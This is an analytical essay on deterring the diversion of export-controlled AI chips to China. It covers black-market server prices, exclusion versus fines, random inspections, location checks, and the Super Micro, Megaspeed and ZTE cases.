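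The most recent figure for an Nvidia server on China's black market is $3 million, from 方 (2026), *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, a Taiwanese news report that relies on the South China Morning Post. That is $2.45 million above the US price, but it is an asking price. Resellers in Shenzhen said that B300 servers had sold out and that buyers were settling for older chips. One broker told 财经杂志 that he had spent two months looking for B300s without completing a deal. He had come across false bank records, and had found 40 or 50 other brokers outside a hotel where the owner of some servers was supposed to be staying.

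Prices in contracts for later delivery are probably a better guide to what a diverter receives than asking prices for servers on hand. On 8 September one company offered B300 servers in Shenzhen for 10.3 million yuan each, tax included, with delivery in four to eight weeks. Sellers with servers on hand were asking more than 15 million that month. Without China's 13 per cent value-added tax, the contract price is about $1.36 million, roughly $800,000 more than the server costs in the United States. The diverter has to share that difference with shippers, brokers and anyone it bribes.

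So the gross gain in the autumn of 2026 was between $800,000 and $2.45 million per server. At that rate, the company in the invented example would need to divert only about 20 to 60 servers to gain $50 million. Real orders can be larger. An employee of a company that procures servers for Chinese customers said that B300s from what the trade calls regular channels come in lots of at least 128. One such lot would bring in between $102 million and $314 million before smuggling costs. Even the lower figure exceeds the $97.6 million that the invented company would lose from three years of exclusion. Permanent exclusion could still deter the company, but q would have to exceed 28 per cent at the lower figure and 87 per cent at the higher one.

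A supplier could apply Eaton and Gersovitz's lending limit to chips by selling servers in small batches and holding back each batch until it had inspected the previous one. If q were 50 per cent and the exclusion lasted three years, the hypothetical company would have reason not to divert a batch of up to 19 servers at the highest gain, or up to 60 at the lowest. But most large data centres need far more servers than that, and their owners would object to waiting for inspections.

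A data centre that sells a server it is already using also gives up the rent it could earn. 方 reports that a B300 recently rented for $7.19 an hour in the United States. At that rate, a server with eight of them would earn about $500,000 a year before costs if customers rented it around the clock. A Chinese buyer paying $3 million would offer about six years' rent at once.

### Enforcement also raises the reward

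Part of the price rise came from enforcement. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* attributes the near-doubling by spring to strong demand and a smuggling crackdown that dried up black-market supply. A crackdown raises q for every smuggler, but it also raises G for those who still get through. Between April and December, the gap between Chinese and American prices grew more than fivefold, from about $450,000 to $2.45 million. If a 10 per cent chance of exclusion was just enough to deter a company in April, deterring it in December would have required a chance of about 54 per cent.

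Higher prices and empty shelves are consistent with a successful crackdown, since they suggest that fewer chips were reaching China than buyers wanted, which is the aim of the controls. But higher prices also make diversion more tempting for companies that can still obtain chips lawfully, so BIS has to increase the penalty or the chance of detection just to deter them as well as it did before.

Beijing's decisions also affect the profit from diversion. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese customs had frozen imports of chips that Washington had approved, which pushed buyers towards the black market. Servers with the A100, a five-year-old chip, tripled in price to as much as 600,000 yuan, or $82,000. The operator of a data centre outside China may therefore be tempted to divert even hardware it is about to retire. The gain per server is small, but selling the hardware lawfully may bring only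 its scrap value.

### Exclusion compared with a fine

A company can also be fined, but the legal maximum, the greater of about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, is low compared with these prices. If a company diverts a B300 server it bought for $550,000, and BIS values the transaction at that price, the maximum fine is $1.1 million. The gap in December prices was $2.45 million, so the company could pay the maximum fine on every server and still gain $1.35 million on each, before costs. If it gained only $800,000 per server, the fine could deter it, but only if the chance of paying it were above 73 per cent.

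BIS could get a larger fine by charging the resale in China, which might be worth $3 million and carry a maximum fine of $6 million. But as an American agency, BIS often cannot make the seller in that deal pay.

BIS officials consider the limit too low. Peters (2026), the head of export enforcement, told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that the fines "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He compared them with the penalty for illegal arms exports, which can reach about $1.2 million per transaction. In July, his superior, Kessler (2026), wrote in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the penalties before the Trump administration were "anemic".

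Penalties have since risen under existing law. Peters said that Applied Materials had agreed to pay $252 million, the most the law allowed, for illegally exporting chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. Since the maximum is twice the transaction value, the exports were probably worth about $126 million. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, paid $95 million in a separate case. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* also describes penalties as rising and notes that pending legislation could raise fines further.

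One of these proposals is the ECRA Penalty Increase Act, named after the 2018 law that authorises the controls. The House version would raise the fixed maximum fine to $1.2 million and the alternative maximum to four times the transaction value (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement*, 2025). Senators Kennedy and Kim have a bill with the same name (U.S. Senate, *ECRA Penalty Increase Act*). Under the House version, the maximum fine for diverting a $550,000 server would be $2.2 million. That is less than the highest estimate of the gain from diversion, but a 36 per cent chance of paying it would cancel out the lowest estimate.

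Brokers in Shenzhen have already seen penalties fail to keep up with rising prices. The September contract required the seller to pay 30 per cent of the contract's value if it resold the promised servers to someone else. One broker gave the example of a seller that agrees to deliver a server for 7 million yuan, then sees the market price reach 13 million before it arrives. The seller can pay the 2.1 million yuan penalty, sell to the higher bidder and end up 3.9 million yuan better off. The broker said, perhaps with some exaggeration, that all the B300s available for immediate sale had come from contracts broken in this way.

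Exclusion has no such ceiling, because its cost to a company depends on the company's future profits, π, which can be many times the value of the diverted goods. A large cloud company that risked its chip supply to sell ten servers would stand to lose far more than it gained. Exclusion is also easier than a fine for BIS to impose abroad. BIS may never collect a fine from a foreign company with no American assets, but it can refuse to license the company's next order without anyone's help.

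Exclusion penalises a company equally whether it diverts one server or a hundred, so a company that has decided to risk its supply has every reason to divert as much as it can. A fine grows with each server, so the two penalties work better together. With a 50 per cent chance of detection and the highest estimate of the gain, three years of exclusion would deter the invented company from diverting up to 19 servers. Adding the maximum fine raises that to 25, and making the exclusion permanent as well raises it to 94.

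Exclusion also harms third parties more than a fine does. Becker favoured fines where offenders could pay them, because a fine transfers money while imprisonment uses up resources. When BIS excludes a company, Nvidia may lose a customer and the company's honest clients may lose computing power. This is a good reason to fine companies that can pay instead of excluding them, provided Congress makes the fines large enough.

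### Who has enough to lose

π varies between companies and can change quickly. It is probably highest just before a new generation of chips is released, when a cloud company that cannot buy them risks losing customers to rivals that can. Once the company has the new chips, it can run them for years whatever BIS does, so the threat of exclusion weakens until the company needs to buy again.

A change in the rules can also reduce π suddenly. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers put thousands of B300s on the market after the November 2026 rule. According to two people familiar with the sales, the chips were meant for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. A week before the rule came out, Downing reported that Nvidia had already given its cloud partners a 51 per cent quota for non-Chinese customers. An operator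 that had planned to serve mostly Chinese clients now expects less profit from licensed chips, so it has less reason to fear losing them. It may also own chips it can't use as planned, while Chinese buyers are offering record prices.

Such an operator still has lawful choices. Stan reports that data centres in Asia were trying to rent their spare capacity to American customers. Rents outside China were falling because more capacity had come on offer. Inside China, 方 reports, B300 rents had risen by nearly 10 per cent since mid-November. As this gap widens, the lawful choice becomes less attractive compared with diversion.

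The threat is even weaker against companies that receive no chips. Nvidia has reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. A Malaysian data centre operator that expects the halt to last has no future supply to protect and gains nothing by obeying export rules. It still has a good deal to lose if it expects shipments to resume soon for companies with clean records.

Expectations about American policy also affect G. 方 reports that President Trump has said the United States might allow Blackwell sales to China within two or three years, once newer hardware is available. Lawful sales would reduce the premium on smuggled Blackwell chips, so anyone planning to divert them would want to do so soon, while prices are high. Chinese companies might follow the export rules more closely, since they would have a lawful supply to lose. But Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun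 moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, and the more they can rely on these, the higher s becomes.

Many of the people in the Shenzhen trade have no lawful chip business to protect. 财经杂志 describes newcomers who used to run restaurants or beauty salons, sell gold or mine bitcoin. Exclusion can't deter them, but most of them can't get servers from Nvidia themselves. Taiwanese prosecutors say that buyers of B300 servers must pass Nvidia's review and declare the end use, and that orders of eight or more lead to a site inspection. The brokers therefore depend on a company that Nvidia trusts, and that company may lose a great deal if it is excluded.

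Large Chinese technology companies also appear to worry about losing American supplies. The Standard's sources said many of them avoid keeping Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of US sanctions. They were still driving up demand for it. The threat seems to have changed how they obtain the chips more than whether they do, though the only evidence for this comes from four anonymous industry sources.

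Even a company that would lose a lot if it were cut off from future chips may employ someone who would not bear that loss. In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people over a scheme to send B300 servers to mainland China. They allege that a company posed as the final user and bought servers from Super Micro in three batches, with help from managers at the Taiwanese offices of both Nvidia and Super Micro. They also allege that another company advanced the money to avoid scrutiny and that a firm in Japan served as a transit point.

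A manager who takes a bribe in such a scheme keeps all of it, while the employer's shareholders would bear most of the cost of an exclusion. The manager risks a job and perhaps the value of some shares, but not $97.6 million in lost profit. Exclusion can still deter the manager indirectly, because an employer that fears losing its chips has reason to audit its sales staff and require several people to approve large orders. If the manager can fool the employer as well, deterrence depends on personal penalties for the manager, such as prison and confiscation of the bribe.

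## Detecting a violation and identifying who is responsible

The threat of exclusion deters a company from diverting chips only if the company expects BIS to catch it when it does and not to punish it when it doesn't. BIS therefore has to detect that chips have been diverted and then identify which company is responsible.

### From a missing chip to a responsible company

If inspectors visit a data centre in Malaysia and find a server missing, they cannot tell from its absence alone who is responsible or whether it has left the country. The American exporter may have sold it knowing that the buyer was a front for somebody in China. A reseller may have sent it to Shenzhen and forged the delivery papers. The owner of the data centre may have sold it, or a tenant may have removed it from a room that the owner never enters. It may also be in a warehouse a few miles away.

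Malaysia's trade ministry said that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian affiliate of Megaspeed, imported its own servers and AI chips and used them in data centres it rented (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). This arrangement makes blame hard to assign, because a data centre's owner may supply little more than space, power and cooling, and may have no list of the servers inside. If a server disappeared, excluding the owner could punish it for what its tenant did, though an owner who helped remove the server would deserve the penalty.

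Whether companies further up the chain are responsible depends largely on the legal standard of "knowledge". Under the EAR, a company has knowledge of a fact if it is certain of it or aware of a high probability that it is true. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that the company consciously disregarded what it knew or deliberately avoided finding out, so it does not need a message in which the seller admits that the chips are going to China. Avellar and Grunewald give two examples of warning signs: an order that does not fit the buyer's stated needs, and a configuration that would not suit the declared location. A seller also may not tell its staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use.

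A small trading firm might order 500 servers for delivery to an ordinary office. A seller that shipped them without asking where they would run would have trouble denying knowledge of a violation. But if the buyer produced a lease on a real data centre and the seller checked it, BIS might have no case against the seller, even if the servers ended up in China and BIS was sure that somebody had broken the law. The only party left to penalise may be a shell company, which loses nothing when BIS excludes it.

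BIS also lacks much of the evidence it would need. Its export filings record what a company has received over the years, not what it holds today, and Avellar and Grunewald note that the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Data centres with validated end-user status, however, must keep such logs and report twice a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) makes the more general point that export controls rely on somebody being able to verify how a chip is used after its sale, but do not provide a way to do it.

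### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a remedy in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). BIS would keep a register of exported AI chips, and owners would have to report whenever they resold, lost or destroyed one. Every two weeks BIS would pick serial numbers at random and tell the owners to present those chips for inspection. The number of inspections it needs is

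n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

- n is the number of chips BIS inspects.
- S is the number of controlled chips in the world outside the United States.
- N is the number of smuggled chips that BIS wants to be able to detect.
- p is the confidence it wants, meaning the chance of finding at least one smuggled chip if smugglers have taken N of them.

If smugglers have taken N of the S chips, a chip picked at random has a 1 − N/S chance of being where it should be. The chance that a check of n chips finds none missing is therefore (1 − N/S)ⁿ. BIS wants this chance to be no higher than 1 − p, and solving for n gives the formula.

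If 10,000 of a million chips abroad have been smuggled, BIS would need to inspect ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), or 229, chips at random to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one smuggled chip. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 inspections a year, which CNAS rounds to one chip in 2,000. The cost would be modest compared with the $450 million that the administration has asked Congress to give BIS for the 2027 fiscal year. CNAS put it at about $10.9 million a year for 500 inspections and $11.8 million for 5,000. The two figures are close because most of the money would go on staff and equipment that BIS would need in either case.

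Random checks are much worse at finding small schemes. If smugglers had taken 128 B300 servers, which hold 1,024 chips, from a stock of a million chips, 229 inspections would have only a 21 per cent chance of finding any chip missing.

Checks on a single suspicious company can be far more efficient. Nvidia at first could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 or more chips. If those chips had really been gone, asking the company to account for five chips chosen at random would have had a 90 per cent chance of revealing that at least one was missing. CNAS suggested checking risky buyers more and trusted cloud companies less.

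CNAS suggested that if an owner missed the deadline or sent in a chip that had been tampered with, BIS could investigate the current and previous owners, inspect the owner's premises, or issue a temporary denial order if the owner might want to buy more controlled chips. The order would therefore apply to companies that exclusion can hurt.

The arithmetic holds only if the register is complete. A smuggler who doesn't register a chip, or who reports it as destroyed, will never receive a request for it. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting facilities in Iraq and missed a clandestine nuclear weapons programme there in the late 1980s. Chip inspectors who work from a list could miss smuggled chips in the same way.

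The inspections also have to be hard to fool. In the worked example, if owners could deceive inspectors on half of the smuggled chips, BIS would need 459 checks for the same confidence. All of this is hypothetical for now, since Avellar and Grunewald's September 2026 paper describes the register as something BIS could create.

### Site visits, return requests and signal delays

Avellar and Grunewald rate site visits, random return requests and signal-delay location checks as highly effective. They rate video inspections as medium, and checks of export documents as low because smugglers can forge paperwork. These ratings are based more on judgement than on measurement, and nobody yet uses return requests or signal delays to enforce export controls.

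On a site visit, inspectors compare a sample of serial numbers with the records and look for equipment that is missing or does not work. Visits are slow and expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and cases where another check has found something unusual. BIS carried out only about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021 across all types of controlled goods. The host government may also refuse to let the inspectors in.

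A return request gives the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office, which makes it hard to fetch the chip back from China in time. The disruption would be slight. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that technicians replaced about nine in every 2,000 each year because of faults, while CNAS's scheme would call in one in every 2,000. A cheat could still move a serial number from one chip to another, so embassy staff would need training and secure storage. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

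A signal-delay check works without anyone touching the chip. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key stored inside it. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the landmark is in Singapore, that rules out China, whose nearest territory on the mainland or Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres away. Northern Thailand is much closer to the Chinese border, so a check there would need a nearer landmark and a faster reply.

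An owner can delay the chip's reply, but this only widens the area where the chip could be. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that an implausibly wide area would be a reason to investigate. Making a distant chip look close is harder, though Avellar and Grunewald say an adversary might do it with faster private network links or by taking control of a landmark server. They cite estimates that the verification system would cost less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. Researchers have built a basic version of the system for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own.

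A signal-delay check works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network. This limit would have mattered in the Megaspeed case, where Nvidia said it had located most of the missing chips after visiting more warehouses. The check could not have shown whether an uninstalled chip was in a warehouse in Singapore or on a lorry in Guangdong.

Congress may make location checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House a few days later. The act would make the Commerce Department require location verification on exported advanced chips, but it leaves the choice of technique open. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, but it had not become law by that September. In late November, Pereira's *US Blacklists Megaspeed Over AI Chip Diversion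 and Security Concerns* reported that bipartisan export-control bills were heading for the year-end defence legislation, but did not name them.

Even a perfect location check would miss computing power diverted through rental, because a chip can be in the right building in Johor while it trains a model for a forbidden customer. To detect that, an auditor has to examine how much computing power the operator supplies and to whom. Avellar and Grunewald rate such audits as medium in effectiveness, and cloud companies may resist them because the audits expose customers' business.

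### Dummy servers in the Super Micro case

In 2026 federal prosecutors in New York indicted three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee. The case concerns $2.5 billion of servers that allegedly went to a single pass-through company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators sent servers on to China and then had to account for them when inspectors came.

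According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the defendants used non-working physical copies of the servers, repackaged with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. During the inspection, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

If the allegations are true, an inspector who counted the servers and read the stickers might have found nothing wrong. Insiders at a server maker are well placed to get the labels right. A clean inspection would then have done harm, because the buyer could have cited it when ordering more servers.

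Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors obtain the names and credentials of the company's representatives in advance, examine the stickers for tampering and test whether the equipment runs. A stronger test is to switch on a server and have its chips prove their identity with their secret keys, which a dummy cannot do. That takes longer, so they would screen a site by serial number first and then use the keys to confirm the result. Asking the conspirators to return a chip might also have caused them trouble, because they would have had to produce a genuine one within two days.

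The indictment also makes it harder to decide whom to exclude. The pass-through company is the obvious candidate, but the people behind such a scheme could set up another. Stopping Super Micro's exports would be a much heavier penalty, and most of it would fall on shareholders, staff and customers who had no part in the scheme. Prosecuting individuals avoids that problem if an American court can reach them.

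### Megaspeed

BIS took far longer to exclude Megaspeed than Nvidia did to stop selling to it. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

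BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the end-use check. The investigation began sometime in 2024, so the listing came 23 to 35 months after the first official suspicion.

Neither department has explained the delay. Criminal investigators may have wanted more time to collect evidence, or officials may have thought a listing less urgent once Nvidia had stopped selling. But the listing came within weeks of news reports about close ties between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which suggests that publicity sped it up. Pereira reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying that Commerce "had the pen". Pereira also reports that Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill to force a decision on Megaspeed within 30 days.

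Nvidia's refusal probably hurt the company badly, since its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). But a supplier's private list doesn't bind other sellers, and other companies considering diversion could see no government penalty for it until the listing. The delay itself also weakens deterrence, as the earlier calculation showed.

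The listing covers seven companies: Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, three Malaysian subsidiaries, a Thai subsidiary and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean company owned by Alibaba. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they could divert advanced chips, which is not a finding that any of them had done so. BIS therefore did not have to establish which company, if any, was responsible for a diversion. A week earlier, the Commerce and Justice departments had said only that criminal conduct "may have occurred", and they announced no charges.

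The reach of the ban is in dispute. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that the entries lack the usual footnote that extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing American technology. This could matter because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. A BIS spokesperson rejected that reading and told reporters that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever it was made.

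Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 12 November, before the listing, it said it had cooperated with American inspections and had hired a US law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The law firm will also review Megaspeed's compliance with export rules. The company did not answer Liang's request for comment on the listing.

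Other governments have been more cautious than BIS. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police found no offence but warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning, and that investigations there continue. Malaysia's trade ministry had made routine visits to data centres that Speedmatrix used, but Tan reports that the ministry denied having cleared the company. Even if inspectors find the expected servers on the day of a visit, they learn little about where other servers went before it.

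### Certain punishment or severe punishment

Research on corporate crime gives little support for relying on severity alone, even though lengthening an exclusion costs BIS less than catching more violators. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), a systematic review by Sally Simpson and colleagues, found no consistent evidence that laws and punishments deter companies when governments use them alone. Combinations of measures, such as regular inspections backed by penalties, had a clearer effect.

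The review is only indirect evidence about chips. The companies it covered were mostly easier to find and inspect than a reseller in Bangkok, and few could have gained $2 million by moving one box across a border. Both differences make inspection more important for chip controls.

American penalties have become more severe. The Commerce and Justice departments say that fines in export-control cases are 18 times as high as under the Biden administration. They also say that 17 defendants have been charged in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling. That is a small number compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025 alone, although one defendant may have handled thousands.

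Meanwhile, listings became rarer. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that BIS had added no one to the list since October 2025. Smuggling networks keep changing their intermediaries, so without additions the list covers fewer of the companies involved. A reseller watching BIS during those months could have concluded that exclusion, though severe, was unlikely.

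### The cost of excluding an innocent company

A mistaken exclusion can ruin a company that did nothing wrong, and much of the damage falls on others. Clients lose computing power, landlords lose a tenant and lenders may not be repaid. Liang notes that listed companies may struggle to obtain even spare parts from the United States. BIS also treats any transaction with them as a warning sign, which gives banks and suppliers a reason to avoid even legal dealings with them.

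Punishing honest companies by mistake also weakens deterrence, because a company's incentive to obey depends on how much obeying reduces its risk of punishment. If BIS excluded 10 per cent of honest companies, a three-year exclusion would deter the invented cloud company only if BIS caught more than 61 per cent of guilty ones, up from 51 per cent if it made no such mistakes.

Random inspections would produce some of these mistakes. Suppose honest owners fail one return request in 200 because a courier is late or a clerk recorded the wrong serial number. An operator with 100,000 chips would receive about 50 requests a year at CNAS's rate, and would have a 22 per cent chance of failing at least one in any given year. If BIS issued a denial order after every failure, it would cut off an honest data centre company of this size about once every four or five years. A failed request is therefore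 a good reason to send inspectors, but not to stop shipments unless more failures follow.

Apex may have been wrongly excluded. Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous", says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and plans to "seek all legal avenues", according to *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026). Corporate records show that in June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged some of its computer and network equipment to Apex as security for contractual obligations. A company can hold such a pledge without ever handling a chip, but a Chinese technology company might also finance somebody else's purchase of Nvidia servers so that it could use them without owning them. The pledge is consistent with both explanations, and BIS has not published evidence that would show which is correct.

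The listing may do little to reduce Apex's access to AI chips, because exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to a subsidiary of a Chinese company. Apex loses easy access to ordinary American goods and software, and Alibaba's reputation suffers.

Megaspeed has more to gain from proving its innocence, and its chip census could help if it accounts for every serial number. But BIS would have reason to treat the result with care because Megaspeed is paying for the census, and even a complete count would not show who had used the chips. Even a convincing report might not be enough, because removal from the Entity List requires a unanimous committee vote.

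## Whether the threat and the promise are believed

Exclusion deters a company only if the company expects to lose its chip supply if it violates the rules and to keep it if it complies. In *The Art of Commitment* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling made the same point about the threat "One more step and I shoot", which can stop a man only if he also believes he won't be shot if he stands still.

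A chip buyer can doubt either half. It may think that BIS would settle for a fine, or that Washington will soon cut off its whole country however well it behaves. Both doubts weaken deterrence in the earlier example, where an invented cloud company could gain $50 million by diverting a shipment and would lose $97.6 million from a three-year exclusion. With no fine, diversion does not pay when

$50 million < c × t × (1 − u) × $97.6 million

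- c is the chance that BIS catches the company.
- t is the chance that BIS then carries out the exclusion.
- u is the chance that the company loses the same supply even if it obeys.

If the company has no doubts about the threat or the promise, t is 100 per cent and u is zero, so c has to exceed 51 per cent to deter it. If it puts t at 80 per cent and u at 20 per cent, c has to exceed 80 per cent. If it puts t at 70 per cent and u at 30 per cent, even certain detection would not deter it.

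The two doubts do equal damage, but governments pay far more attention to threats than to promises. In *When Do Threats Work?*, Reid Pauly (2025) counted both in the US National Security Strategy, which sets out American foreign-policy aims, and found about thirteen times as many threats as assurances. He also describes an "assurance dilemma", in which a government makes its promise less believable by making its threat more believable. The November 2026 rule may have had this effect. By requiring licences for five countries at once, BIS showed it was willing to act, but it also restricted buyers with clean records, so a Malaysian company that had obeyed every rule might doubt that it had gained anything by doing so.

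A company may also fear that one part of the government will punish it after it has satisfied another, or that admitting one offence will lead investigators to others. Both fears matter for chip controls, because BIS shares power over the controls with the White House, Congress and other departments, and relies partly on companies to report their own violations.

BIS can win trust in its promises more easily than in its threats. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a summary of another of Schelling's books, points out that every kept promise adds to a record that others can check. When a threat works, BIS never has to carry it out, so other companies don't learn whether it would have. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a target's trust in an assurance depends partly on the other side's reputation for restraint. To build that reputation,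 BIS has to leave compliant buyers alone, even when it would be convenient to pressure them.

### What exclusion costs the country that imposes it

Excluding a company takes a customer away from American suppliers, whereas fining it brings the US government money. When BIS cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, American suppliers provided an estimated 25 to 30 per cent of the components in its products, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary. They included Qualcomm, which made the chips in ZTE's phones, and Corning, which made the glass. The ban covered even ordinary components and commercial software. *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018) reports that it shook the telecoms industry worldwide. Phone companies that run their networks on ZTE's equipment need ZTE to stay in business, even if it has broken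 American law.

The excluded company's government may also object, and it can raise the exclusion in talks on other issues. This makes it much more awkward for the United States to exclude a large Chinese company than a reseller that no government wants to defend.

These costs affect whether a buyer believes the threat. Schelling notes that a deterrent threat can be out of proportion to what it protects, because nobody has to carry it out if it works. Once a punishment has begun, however, the side imposing it has to be able to bear its costs for as long as it lasts. A company facing a seven-year ban can reasonably ask whether the United States would bear them that long.

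Part of the cost of excluding a buyer depends on demand for AI chips. When Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, it can sell the excluded company's chips to the next customer, so the exclusion costs it little. In a glut, the exclusion would cost Nvidia a sale and give it more reason to lobby against the penalty. The threat is therefore most believable during a shortage, which is also when a buyer has the most to fear from losing its place in the queue.

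### ZTE, from settlement to ban and back

In March 2017, ZTE admitted 380 violations of the export rules and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion. It had supplied American equipment to Iran without licences, shipped telecoms equipment to North Korea and lied to investigators. The government suspended $300 million of the penalty, and BIS suspended a seven-year denial order. In return, ZTE had to submit six audit reports, answer questions truthfully and commit no new violations.

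ZTE broke those terms within months. According to BIS's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, ZTE had told the US government in two letters that it had disciplined, or would discipline, 39 employees and officials involved in the violations. After BIS asked in February 2018 for details of their jobs, pay and bonuses, ZTE admitted that the letters contained false statements. It had sent the promised reprimands only after BIS asked about them, and all but one of the employees concerned had received their 2016 bonuses.

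ZTE argued that it could not have lied deliberately, because it would not have risked a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid sending reprimands and cutting bonuses. BIS replied that ZTE had taken equally unwise risks throughout the investigation, and that another $300 million fine was unlikely to reform a company that had already paid $892 million and gone on lying. BIS activated the denial order in full on 15 April. The law firm Steptoe gives the order's end date as 13 March 2025.

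In early May, ZTE announced that its major operations had stopped. On 13 May, President Trump said that he and President Xi were working to give the company "a way to get back into business, fast". Thompson Hine (2018), another law firm, says he did so against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials. Trump said that too many jobs in China had been lost because of the ban, and he was negotiating a trade deal with Beijing at the time.

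BIS and ZTE reached a new settlement in June. ZTE had to pay another $1 billion, place $400 million in escrow and replace its board and senior managers. It also had to spend ten years under a compliance team chosen by BIS and, according to JD Supra, submit nine audit reports. After ZTE had paid, BIS's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) ended the 89-day ban on 13 July and left ZTE under a new, suspended ten-year denial order.

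The ZTE case is strong evidence that exclusion can hurt. It stopped most of a large company's business within a month, and ZTE then accepted much stricter terms than it had in 2017, including new leadership and a compliance team chosen by BIS. The threat of exclusion is credible to a company that depends on American parts.

But ZTE also showed that a company can bargain its way out. A ban due to last almost seven years ended after three months because the President wanted it lifted, and BIS accepted money and supervision instead. Unlike a fine, exclusion is supposed to have no limit on how much a company can lose. If a company expects to buy its way back, the price of doing so becomes the limit. ZTE's price was high, but a company considering a very profitable diversion could weigh a similar price against the expected profit.

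Other companies are unlikely to get the same treatment. ZTE was China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, and Xi could ask for help on its behalf during trade talks, while a Thai reseller has no such advocate. The reversal probably weakened the threat most for large Chinese companies and for companies whose governments have something Washington wants.

The suspended denial had already failed once. ZTE sent its second false letter in July 2017, four months after agreeing to the order that could destroy it. Perhaps the managers who protected their colleagues' bonuses did not expect BIS to check, or cared more about their colleagues than about a remote danger to the company. Even a believable penalty does little if the people making the decision don't expect anyone to check.

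Companies may also have learned from the ban not to admit wrongdoing, since ZTE's admission led directly to its exclusion. BIS could answer that ZTE confessed only after investigators asked for records that would have exposed it. To encourage honest reporting, BIS would have to be much more lenient with companies that come forward unprompted.

Congress then put the promise in doubt. Malay Mail (2018) reports that the Senate was preparing to vote on blocking the June settlement, and *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE* (2018) describes continued support in both parties for restoring the ban after BIS had ended it. If Congress had succeeded, ZTE would have paid $1 billion for access and then lost it. The next company offered such a deal would have had good reason to refuse.

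The new suspended denial still matters. Reuters' *China's ZTE may pay more than $1 billion to the US* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department was reviewing whether ZTE had broken the 2018 agreement, in connection with a Justice Department investigation into alleged bribery abroad. The ban could return if the two sides failed to settle, and ZTE still bought from Qualcomm, Intel and AMD.

### Applied Materials and Seagate

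BIS has also used suspended denials against American companies. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252.5 million to settle a case over chipmaking equipment for SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The settlement included a three-year denial order, but BIS suspended it, so Applied Materials could keep exporting.

BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) requires the company to pay the fine within 30 days and submit two audits, the first by 1 July 2027 and the second by 1 July 2028. If it does both, BIS will waive the denial of its export privileges after three years. If it does not, BIS may bar it from exports for three years and revoke its licences.

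Those conditions do not include a new violation. BIS could activate ZTE's denial if ZTE broke the export rules again, but under the wording of the Applied Materials order, another illegal shipment would not by itself activate the denial, and BIS would have to bring a new case. The threat therefore gives the company more reason to pay and file its reports than to avoid another diversion. The audits still help, because the company must hand over the records of any violations they uncover.

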